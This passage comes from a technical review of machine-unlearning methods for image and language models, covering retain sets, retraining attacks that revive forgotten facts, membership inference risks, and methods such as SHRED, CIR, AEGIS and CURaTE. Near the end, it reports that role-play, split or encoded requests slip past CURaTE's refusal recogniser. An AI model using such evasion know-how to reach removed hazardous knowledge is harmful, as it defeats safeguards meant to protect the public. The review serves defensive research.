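Many tests miss facts that a model can still infer. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) criticises TOFU and MUSE for not checking whether a model can reconstruct the target from related knowledge. *GONE* does check this, using questions that require chains of two or three facts. But a model that connects Camila to Lena through Xavier may have kept the linking facts whether or not they were in the retain set. Showing that the retain set was responsible would require a second model, trained to the same degree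 of forgetting without those facts in its retain set.

### Neighbours that block forgetting

A retain example can also cause problems without implying anything about the forget set, if the model processes the two in nearly the same way. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this with CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The classes form 20 groups of five, and a ResNet-18 model has to name the group each image belongs to. The forget set is the images of aquarium fish. The neighbours are the other four classes in the fish group, and the remaining 95 classes are distant examples.

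Their method has two stages because the neighbours get in the way of forgetting. The first stage protects only the distant images. Let *g* be the current prediction loss on these images minus its original value. Training then reduces

−(prediction loss on forget images) + λ × *g* + (μ/2) × *g*²

where μ is a constant. After each step, λ changes by μ × *g*, so the protection becomes stronger while the distant images are doing worse than before and weaker when they are doing better.

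The second stage repairs the model's performance on the neighbours. It takes the gradient of their prediction loss and removes the parts that lie along the forget gradient and the distant gradient. To a first approximation, the remaining step lowers the loss on the neighbours without changing the average loss on the forget and distant sets. GRACE uses a similar projection, but to choose retain examples rather than to change the update.

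Cheng and colleagues also tried protecting the neighbours from the start. The table shows the percentage of images the model classified correctly, first for images it had trained on and then for new ones.

| Training | Aquarium fish | Other fish |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.99% / 90.00% | 100% / 80.00% |
| First stage, distant images protected | 0.00% / 0.00% | 0.10% / 0.00% |
| First stage, neighbours also protected | 7.13% / 5.00% | 98.30% / 72.75% |
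| Both stages | 0.00% / 2.33% | 98.17% / 78.17% |

Protecting the neighbours from the start left accuracy on the forgotten training images at 7.13%, compared with 0.00% for the two-stage method, which protected only distant images in its first stage. The leakage is small, since guessing among 20 groups would give 5%. The two-stage method also did better on new images of other fish.

Whether 7.13% counts as a failure depends on the purpose of unlearning. A model trained from scratch without any aquarium fish still put 38.40% of them in the fish group, presumably because they look like other fish. If the aim is to imitate such a model, both versions removed too much. Cheng and colleagues aim instead for the lowest possible accuracy, which makes sense when the forget set teaches something wrong. In one experiment, a text classifier had learned from false labels that hateful sentences about LGBTQ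 people were normal. The two-stage method reduced agreement with the false labels from 85% to 12%, but also reduced accuracy on harmless sentences about the same people from 98% to 89%.

Repairing the neighbours can also bring back some of what the model forgot, even when the average forget loss stays the same. Suppose that four forgotten images each have a loss of 5. Training on other fish might reduce one loss to 0.2 and raise the other three to 6.6. The average is still 5, but the model now recognises the first image. Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in how the losses are distributed. They sort the losses before and after, and average the squared differences:

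(4.8² + 1.6² + 1.6² + 1.6²) / 4 = 7.68

Without this penalty, accuracy on the forgotten training images rose from zero to 18.87% during the second stage. The penalty prevented that rise, but accuracy on new images of other fish was 78% with it and 87% without it.

Close neighbours don't block forgetting in every model. SCRUB, an older method, raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the model close to the original on retained images. With ResNet-18, it left accuracy at 4% on the forgotten training images and 59% on the neighbours. With a vision transformer, the figures were 2% and almost 100%. The transformer may represent aquarium fish more distinctly, which would remove the conflict as the third feature did in the two-weight model.

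The developer can find the neighbours without labelled groups. For each forget image, Cheng and colleagues also looked up the 20 retained images with the most similar internal features. They treated the 10% of retained images that appeared most often in these lists as neighbours, and the method worked about as well as it did with labelled groups. When they wrongly assigned a fifth of the neighbours to the distant set, accuracy on the forgotten training images stayed at zero, and accuracy on new aquarium fish rose only from 2% to 5%.

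Putting too much weight on the retain loss can also block forgetting. Peleg and colleagues tested this on facts about the Challenger disaster, varying the weight, λ, with the retain set fixed. With GradDiff, raising λ from 2 to 5 increased the share of removed facts that the model revealed from 4% to 60%, while accuracy on retained questions rose only from 45.2% to 47.4%. The effect was irregular, though, since the model also revealed 68% at λ = 0.5. With JensUn, the share stayed between 0% and 4% for every λ from 0.25 to 2. How much weight the retain loss can have without blocking forgetting therefore depends heavily on the forget loss.

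Similar conflicts may explain why trigger-matched examples slightly increased harmful compliance in refusal training. In RA², hazardous knowledge survived when forget text moved towards an average of all the anchors. This probably had a different cause, since the retain loss was the same.

### Cues that separate the two sets

A retain set with no overlap at all can also teach the model to react to a word instead of a topic, as happened with the harmless questions about "Challenger". The model may then still reveal the removed knowledge when the word is absent.

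In the experiment by Peleg and colleagues, the model trained on the narrow set with RMU revealed only 4% of the removed facts when asked direct questions, which name the topic. The share rose to 80% when the test also included indirect questions, which don't name it, so the forgetting seems to have depended on the topic's name appearing in the question.

The retain set was only part of the cause, though, and RMU itself was the larger problem. With the same narrow data, a model trained with JensUn revealed none of the facts in reply to direct or indirect questions. With the full SUITE training set, where the word appears in both the forget and retain data, a model trained with RMU still revealed 8% of the facts in reply to direct questions and 68% once the test included indirect ones. The better retain data narrowed this gap a little.

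The opposite error, losing harmless answers near removed material, appears when one query mixes harmless and removed content. Hu and colleagues report that *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with a term common in the forget set. A model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge became sharply less accurate, even though the questions and correct answers stayed the same.

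Hu and colleagues repeated this with many terms. Accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7% with RMU, but changed by less than two percentage points with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. The researchers suggest that these last three methods make the inserted terms less probable, so the model is even less likely to choose the wrong option.

Nearly all the methods did badly when Hu and colleagues combined a forget question with an unrelated retain question. The table shows how much of the original model's answer to the retain question the new model reproduced, from 0 to 1, first for the retain question alone and then for the combined query.

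| Method | Harry Potter | Hazardous knowledge | Famous people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.31 / 0.14 | 0.23 / 0.06 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 0.30 / 0.15 | 0.29 / 0.08 | 0.26 / 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.30 / 0.15 | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.19 / 0.05 |
| NPO with KL | 0.30 / 0.14 | 0.20 / 0.03 | 0.21 / 0.06 |

The scores fell by half or more in every case. Adding a KL retain loss made almost no difference, which suggests that protecting separate harmless prompts doesn't prepare a model for mixed ones. But the results table doesn't include the original model's score on combined queries, so it's unclear how much of the drop unlearning caused. Some of it may have occurred because the model had to answer two questions at once.

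One possible remedy is to include mixed prompts in the retain set, with a good answer to the harmless part. JensUn++ does something similar. When it trains on a retain question, it may put a forget question and a refusal first, so the model has to answer normally straight after refusing. Peleg and colleagues did not test this feature separately.

### When later training revives removed knowledge

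Unlearning damages neighbours of the forget example because their gradients overlap with its own, and the same overlap means that repairing a neighbour can also restore the removed behaviour. In the two-weight model, lowering the forget output by 1 without a retain set lowered the neighbour's output by 0.8. If later training restores the neighbour with the smallest possible update, (0.64, 0.48), the forget output rises by 0.64. This undoes nearly two-thirds of the forgetting, although the later training never used the forget example. If a retain set had fully protected the neighbour, the later training would have had nothing to repair, and the forget output would not have changed.

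Peleg and colleagues tested this with three language models that had unlearned all four SUITE topics at once. They trained each model further on the retain set used in unlearning, with the ordinary prediction loss, until it answered more than 90% of the retained training questions correctly. The retain questions covered other facts, so this training did not simply reteach the removed ones. The table shows the percentage of the 100 removed facts that each model revealed before and after this training.

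| Unlearning method | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3 3B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 95% | 88% | 89% |
| GradDiff | 38% / 62% | 36% / 53% | 53% / 57% |
| JensUn | 8% / 18% | 20% / 45% | 4% / 20% |
| NPO | 35% / 51% | 62% / 54% | 43% / 39% |
| PDU | 62% / 66% | 64% / 71% | 38% / 62% |
| JensUn++ | 8% / 11% | 0% / 23% | 10% / 12% |

The models revealed more facts after further training in 13 of the 15 cases. Both exceptions used NPO, which had left many facts in place before that training. Each model ended up revealing the fewest facts when it had been unlearned with JensUn++, but even then Ministral went from revealing none of the facts after unlearning to revealing 23% after further training.

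These results only partly support the idea that protecting the retain examples from the start would prevent revival. On Llama, the NPO model already answered 94% of the retained training questions correctly, so it had little left to learn from the further training. But the share of removed facts it revealed rose from 35% to 51%.

The experiment also has no comparison with equally intensive training on unrelated text, so it doesn't show how much of the revival came from the retain set. Hu and colleagues provide a rough comparison. They trained unlearned models on either text closely related to the removed subject, text on a neighbouring subject, or meaningless filler, none of which contained the answers to the test questions. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter by gradient ascent, overlap with the original model's answers was 0.29 before this training. It rose to 0.49 with closely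 related text and 0.35 with the neighbouring subject, and stayed at 0.29 with filler.

Text closer to the removed knowledge usually revived more of it, but when that knowledge was about famous people, NPO's score rose slightly more with text about car brands than with text about films and celebrities. Measuring word overlap can also exaggerate how much knowledge has returned. After NPO had removed hazardous knowledge, even filler text raised the score from 0.08 to 0.15. That model had been producing very unnatural text, so some of the rise may only reflect more natural writing.

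Whether the removed behaviour survives or returns also depends on the forgetting method. Peleg and colleagues kept the retain set the same and changed the refusal that JensUn++ teaches. After further training, the model revealed 16% of the facts about the Challenger disaster when the refusal began with "Unfortunately", and 48% when it began with "I". JensUn++ also trains the model to switch to a refusal after it has started to answer. Without that feature, the model revealed 48% of the facts even before further training, although its training loss was close to zero.

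Later training doesn't always revive removed knowledge. When Llama unlearned the four topics one after another with JensUn++, it still revealed none of the facts about the first three after training on the fourth. This training used a lower learning rate than the revival test and taught the model to refuse questions about another topic. A developer who plans to train a model further should therefore repeat the forgetting tests after training it with the data and settings they plan to use.

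### Exposure of the retained examples

Unlearning one person's data can also reduce the privacy of people whose data stays in the training set. In a membership inference attack, an outsider tries to work out whether an example was in a model's training set. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, applied such attacks to image classifiers and language models after unlearning. With two of the leading methods of the time, unlearning made more than half of the remaining training examples more vulnerable to these attacks.

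They also found that attacks using one rule for all examples overestimate privacy, compared with attacks adapted to each example. Cheng and colleagues later reported that a test based on the model's confidence classified 99% of the forgotten training images as never seen. But that test covers only the forget set and doesn't adapt to each image, so it doesn't show whether the retained images became easier to identify.

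The retain loss may add to this exposure by making the model memorise the retain set. On Llama, accuracy on SUITE's retained training questions rose from 44% to 94% with NPO and 95% with PDU, which both train on the answers. It rose only to 47% with JensUn++, which matches the original model's predictions. Memorised examples are generally easier for such attacks to identify, though Peleg and colleagues measured accuracy rather than privacy. Where the original training data is sensitive, a developer can reduce this risk by using public text in the retain set, or a retain loss that doesn't teach the answers.

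## Can a model be trained to forget without training on retain data?

A model that never trains on a retain set can't memorise the set's examples or relearn an unwanted fact from them. Suitable data may also be private or no longer available. Collecting it takes time, and Bae and colleagues want a deployed model to act on a removal request at once. *SHRED* adds that a retain set can bias the whole model towards the subject of its examples. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AEGIS* that a small retain set can't cover everything an image generator learned from its enormous training collection.

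Avoiding damage may also be better than repairing it. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, ran unlearning on hazardous knowledge 50 times and noted when the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1% in each run. They then trained each model on other hazardous facts to see how much knowledge came back. Accuracy never recovered beyond its level at the 0.1% point, so the forgetting up to then lasted, but later forgetting was usually reversible.

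### Filtering the forgetting update

One approach uses the retain gradient as a filter on the forgetting update. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, introduced Disruption Masking, which compares the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss weight by weight. If the two have the same sign for some weight, the change that helps forgetting also lowers the retain loss, so it goes ahead. If the signs differ, the forgetting update leaves that weight alone. For example, with four weights:

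| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gradient | 2 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Retain gradient | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Masked gradient | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The inner product of the first two rows is 2 − 6 − 1 + 2 = −3, so a step without the mask would raise the retain loss by about 3 times the step size. With the mask, the inner product is 2 + 2 = 4, so the retain loss falls. The mask also slows forgetting, reducing the drop in the forget loss from 15 times the step size to 5 times.

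ROSU, the method in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, redirects the update instead. It removes the part of the forget gradient that lies along the retain gradient, using the projection that GRACE applied to the choice of data. In the example this gives (2.3, −2.4, 0.7, −1.6), whose inner product with the retain gradient is zero. The retain loss stays the same to a first approximation, and the forget loss still falls by 14.1 times the step size. Each round of training works as follows:

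1. Compute the forget and retain gradients on a few examples each.
2. Project the forget gradient so that it is orthogonal to the retain gradient.
3. Move the weights a short way in that direction, temporarily, and compute the retain gradient there.
4. Go back, then combine a forgetting step in the projected direction with a step that lowers the retain loss, based on the gradient from step 3.

The restriction reduces forgetting only slightly when the gradients overlap little. If θ is the angle between them, a step in the projected direction achieves sin θ times as much forgetting as an unrestricted step of the same length. At a cosine similarity of 0.87, that is about half as much.

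On TOFU, ROSU scored 0.58 overall for forgetting, privacy and usefulness, compared with 0.54 for RMU and 0.50 for UAM, an earlier method with the same design but without the restriction. ROSU and UAM forgot equally well, but ROSU scored 0.82 for usefulness and UAM scored 0.57. ROSU also lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 28.9%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 57.0%.

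Sondej and colleagues tested masking on three small language models, as part of a method that also trains against a simulated attacker. After an attempt to retrain the removed knowledge, their full method did 40% better than an adapted version of TAR, an earlier method that relies on retain training to repair damage. Masking accounted for most of the improvement. In *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, the same researchers report that orthogonal projection helped less than masking. They didn't test ROSU, which does more than project the gradient.

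However, both complete methods still train on retain data, because they lower the retain loss directly as well as filtering the forgetting update. In ROSU's experiments, keeping only the projected forgetting step made retention worse in every setting tested. One likely reason is that the filter protects only the average of the retain examples it uses. In the example above, the masked update would still raise the loss on a harmless prompt with gradient (−1, 0, 0, 1) by 3 times the step size.

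### Filtering without retain examples

Sondej and Yang demonstrated this weakness with capital cities. Making a small Llama model forget that Paris is the capital of France also weakened its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain, by their estimate 84% as much. They used the fact about Rome and Italy to decide which weights to mask. The masked update still weakened the fact about Madrid 33% as much as it weakened a paraphrase of the fact about Paris, because the weights that matter for Rome and Madrid do not overlap exactly. Masking whole rows and columns of the weight matrix reduced the figure to 5%.

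Their method, CIR, goes further and builds its filter from the forget set. In a layer of the network, the weight update is the product of the incoming activations and the gradients from later layers. CIR finds the directions that many forget texts share in each of these, removes them, and multiplies what is left to get the update. Shared directions presumably represent general things such as grammar or the meaning of "capital", while the remainder is more specific to each fact. The final version removes the average and 24 other directions from the activations, and the average and 36 other directions from the gradients.

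CIR can run with or without a retain loss. It lowered accuracy on hazardous questions after a retraining attack at least 30 times as much as the better of two older methods when it used a retain loss, though the older methods had almost no lasting effect. Without a retain loss, accuracy after the attack was 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity, where guessing would give 25%. Sondej and Yang say this was worse than with retain training, so the filter didn't fully replace the retain set.

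### Keeping the rest of the forget text

*SHRED* uses no separate retain set, but it does have a retain loss. It computes this on parts of the forget text. A sentence about a private person consists partly of names and dates and partly of ordinary language, and only the names and dates need to go. The method has four steps:

1. Run the original model on the forget text and record the probability it gives to each token. Leave out the opening, where the model has too little context to predict well.
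2. Select the half of the tokens with the lowest probabilities. These tend to be names, dates and other specific details.
3. At each selected position, take the original model's predictions, set the probability of the memorised token to zero and rescale the rest. At every other position, leave the predictions unchanged.
4. Train the model to match these targets, using KL divergence.

Suppose the text gives someone's birth month as June, and the original model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "June", 0.3 to "March" and 0.1 to "May". The target is 0 for June, 0.75 for March and 0.25 for May. The model learns to give a plausible wrong month, while the unselected tokens around it keep their original predictions. If rewordings must be forgotten too, a second version also removes the model's other likely choices at that position.

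The table compares SHRED with methods that trained on a retain set. CEU is another such method, and RWKU is a benchmark about real-world entities. Each cell gives the score for remaining unwanted knowledge (lower is better), then the score for usefulness or retained knowledge (higher is better).

| Method | Retain set | TOFU | MUSE, Harry Potter | RWKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Yes | 0.000 / 0.625 | 0.219 / 0.372 | 0.092 / 0.280 |
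| NPO | Yes | 0.294 / 0.557 | 0.250 / 0.446 | 0.506 / 0.605 |
| SimNPO | Yes | 0.663 / 0.613 | 0.298 / 0.512 | 0.549 / 0.605 |
| CEU | Yes | 0.002 / 0.636 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.265 / 0.582 |
| SHRED | No | 0.055 / 0.637 | 0.237 / 0.519 | 0.277 / 0.565 |

SHRED did about as well as the best of the other methods on TOFU and had the best retention on Harry Potter. On RWKU, CEU was slightly better on both scores. SHRED's forgetting also held up well under retraining. After 200 steps of training on 40 of the forgotten TOFU questions, its score for unwanted knowledge rose by 0.15, compared with 0.47 for NPO and 0.67 for RMU. The score of a model that had never seen the TOFU authors being forgotten rose by 0.05.

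SHRED's overall usefulness score on TOFU hides a loss of knowledge close to the forget target. The average probability of the correct answer on retained authors fell from 0.99 to 0.74, whereas CEU kept it at 0.99 and GradDiff at 0.89. The overall score stayed high because the same probability rose from 0.07 to 0.25 for real authors and from 0.02 to 0.11 for world facts. According to the paper, learning about the invented authors had crowded out this general knowledge, and unlearning brought some of it back. That recovery may be welcome, but it doesn't make up for forgetting the wrong authors. Ordinary phrases in the forget text help preserve the model's language, but they contain no facts about the retained authors.

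The developer still has to choose how many tokens to keep. When SHRED selected only 10% of tokens for removal, the model forgot little, and when it selected all of them, the trade-off was worst. Selecting 50% to 75% gave the best results. The method also depends on the forget text containing what the model should forget, so it is a poor fit for WMDP, whose questions cover concepts that never appear in the unlearning texts.

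### Staying close to the original weights

AEGIS, for image generators, replaces the retain loss with a penalty on distance from the original weights:

½ ‖w − w₀‖²

where w holds the current weights and w₀ the original ones. The gradient of this penalty is simply w − w₀, so computing it takes no data. If *g* is the gradient of the forget loss and ⟨*g*, w − w₀⟩ is negative, the next forgetting step would take the model further from its starting point. AEGIS then uses the gradient

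*g* − ω × ( ⟨*g*, w − w₀⟩ / ‖w − w₀‖² ) × (w − w₀)

At ω = 1, this is the same projection as in ROSU, but with the distance the weights have moved so far in place of the retain gradient. AEGIS starts with ω at 0 so that erasure can begin, and raises it as the two gradients conflict. There is no penalty when they don't conflict.

In tests on nudity, AEGIS reduced the success rate of one kind of attack to 8.45%, compared with 64.79% for AdvUnlearn when both methods changed the same part of the generator. Its FID was also better (17.43 compared with 19.34). Most of the gain in robustness came from a separate feature, which searches for an anchor that covers related words such as "naked" as well as "nudity". Without that search, attacks succeeded 52.11% of the time.

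Li and colleagues also replaced the weight penalty with a retain set of object names from COCO, keeping the rest of the method the same. Attack success rose slightly to 9.93%, and FID worsened from 17.43 to 18.15, so training without retain data did better on both measures. But this direct comparison covers only one erased concept and one retain set, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues had found that changing and filtering the retain prompts could more than halve attack success.

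Small changes to the weights can still do a lot of damage near the target. In the two-weight model, a penalty on how far the weights move would lead to the same update as training with no retain set, which lowered the neighbour's output by 0.8, because the penalty doesn't account for which outputs matter. The main tests of AEGIS measure general image quality, so they wouldn't reveal this kind of damage.

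### Recognising requests instead of changing the model

Bae and colleagues leave the language model unchanged. Their system, CURaTE, uses a separate model with about 109 million weights to turn sentences into embeddings. When someone asks for a fact to be forgotten, CURaTE stores the embedding of the request. It then compares the embedding of each user's prompt with the stored ones. If the highest cosine similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.8 or 0.9, the user gets a stock refusal. Otherwise the language model answers as usual.

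In one test, adding a request took 0.04 seconds per round, while methods that retrain the language model took about 3 to 5 minutes. The next table shows word overlap with the correct answers on TOFU after three rounds of removal. GPT-4o wrote the harmless look-alike questions to resemble the forget questions.

| Method | Forgotten authors (lower is better) | Retained authors | Look-alike questions |
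|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.509 | 0.973 | 0.599 |
| GradDiff | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.181 | 0.860 | 0.570 |
| NPO | 0.065 | 0.815 | 0.593 |
| CURaTE | 0.043 | 0.961 | 0.597 |

CURaTE suppressed the most knowledge of any method that still worked, and preserved nearly everything else. But the knowledge remains in the language model, so anyone who can run the model without the recogniser can extract it. Disguised requests can also get past the recogniser. At a threshold of 0.8, it caught 78% of requests that used role-play and 41% of requests split into several pieces, and it performed poorly on encoded text.

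Bae and colleagues write that CURaTE needs no retain set. It does need harmless examples, because the recogniser has to learn where a forget request ends and a merely similar question begins. They took 6,000 ordinary questions and had a language model write a paraphrase of each, along with contrastive questions that look similar but have a different answer. This gave 18,000 pairs. If *d* is 1 minus the cosine similarity of a pair's embeddings, the training loss is proportional to

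- *d*² for a question and its paraphrase
- max(0, 0.5 − *d*)² for a question and its contrastive counterpart

so training pulls paraphrases together and pushes contrastive questions apart until *d* reaches 0.5.

They also tested whether the harmless questions had to be similar ones. Below, precision is the share of the prompts CURaTE refused that it should have refused, and recall is the share of the prompts it should have refused that it did refuse.

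| Training of the recogniser | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Paraphrases and random questions | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases and contrastive questions | 0.90 | 0.93 |

When trained with random questions as its harmless examples, the recogniser refused more harmless prompts than it did without training. Random questions are so easy to tell apart from the material to be forgotten that the recogniser presumably learned to treat anything vaguely similar to that material as a match. A higher threshold might have recovered some of the lost precision. This is still one of the clearest comparisons in the field between random and selected harmless examples, although the method was designed to avoid retain sets.

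Overrefusal also remains. When the forget requests came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the score on look-alike questions fell from 0.70 to 0.59, even though the language model hadn't changed. The score on general common-sense questions fell by only about a point.

### Where the choice of harmless examples has gone

In Disruption Masking and ROSU, the developer still chooses a retain set, and the filter works poorly if that set is badly chosen. With CURaTE, the developer makes this choice when training the recogniser. This saves work because the same 18,000 pairs served all four of its benchmarks, whereas a retain set usually has to suit a particular forget set.

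Instead of requiring a choice of retain data, CIR and SHRED rely on the assumption that what is common or easy to predict is harmless. Sondej and Yang warn that this works for facts but not for tendencies such as deceptiveness or power-seeking, whose internal representations may be common across ordinary text. The assumption would therefore be risky in harmlessness tuning. AEGIS relies instead on the assumption that a smaller change to the weights does less harm.

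All of these methods also rely on harmless examples for evaluation or tuning. Sondej and Yang stop training when the loss on WikiText rises by 0.1%, so they measure acceptable damage on general encyclopaedia text. For hazardous biology, Sondej and colleagues rejected any run that lost more than one point on MMLU, but they first removed all questions on biology and health, so a run could pass even if the model had lost a lot of harmless biology knowledge. CURaTE's best threshold varies between subjects, and finding it requires labelled examples of prompts to refuse and prompts to answer.

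Test examples are easier to supply than training examples. A few hundred may be enough, but they have to include harmless questions close to the removed material, because that is where SHRED lost knowledge of retained authors and CURaTE refused questions it should have let through.
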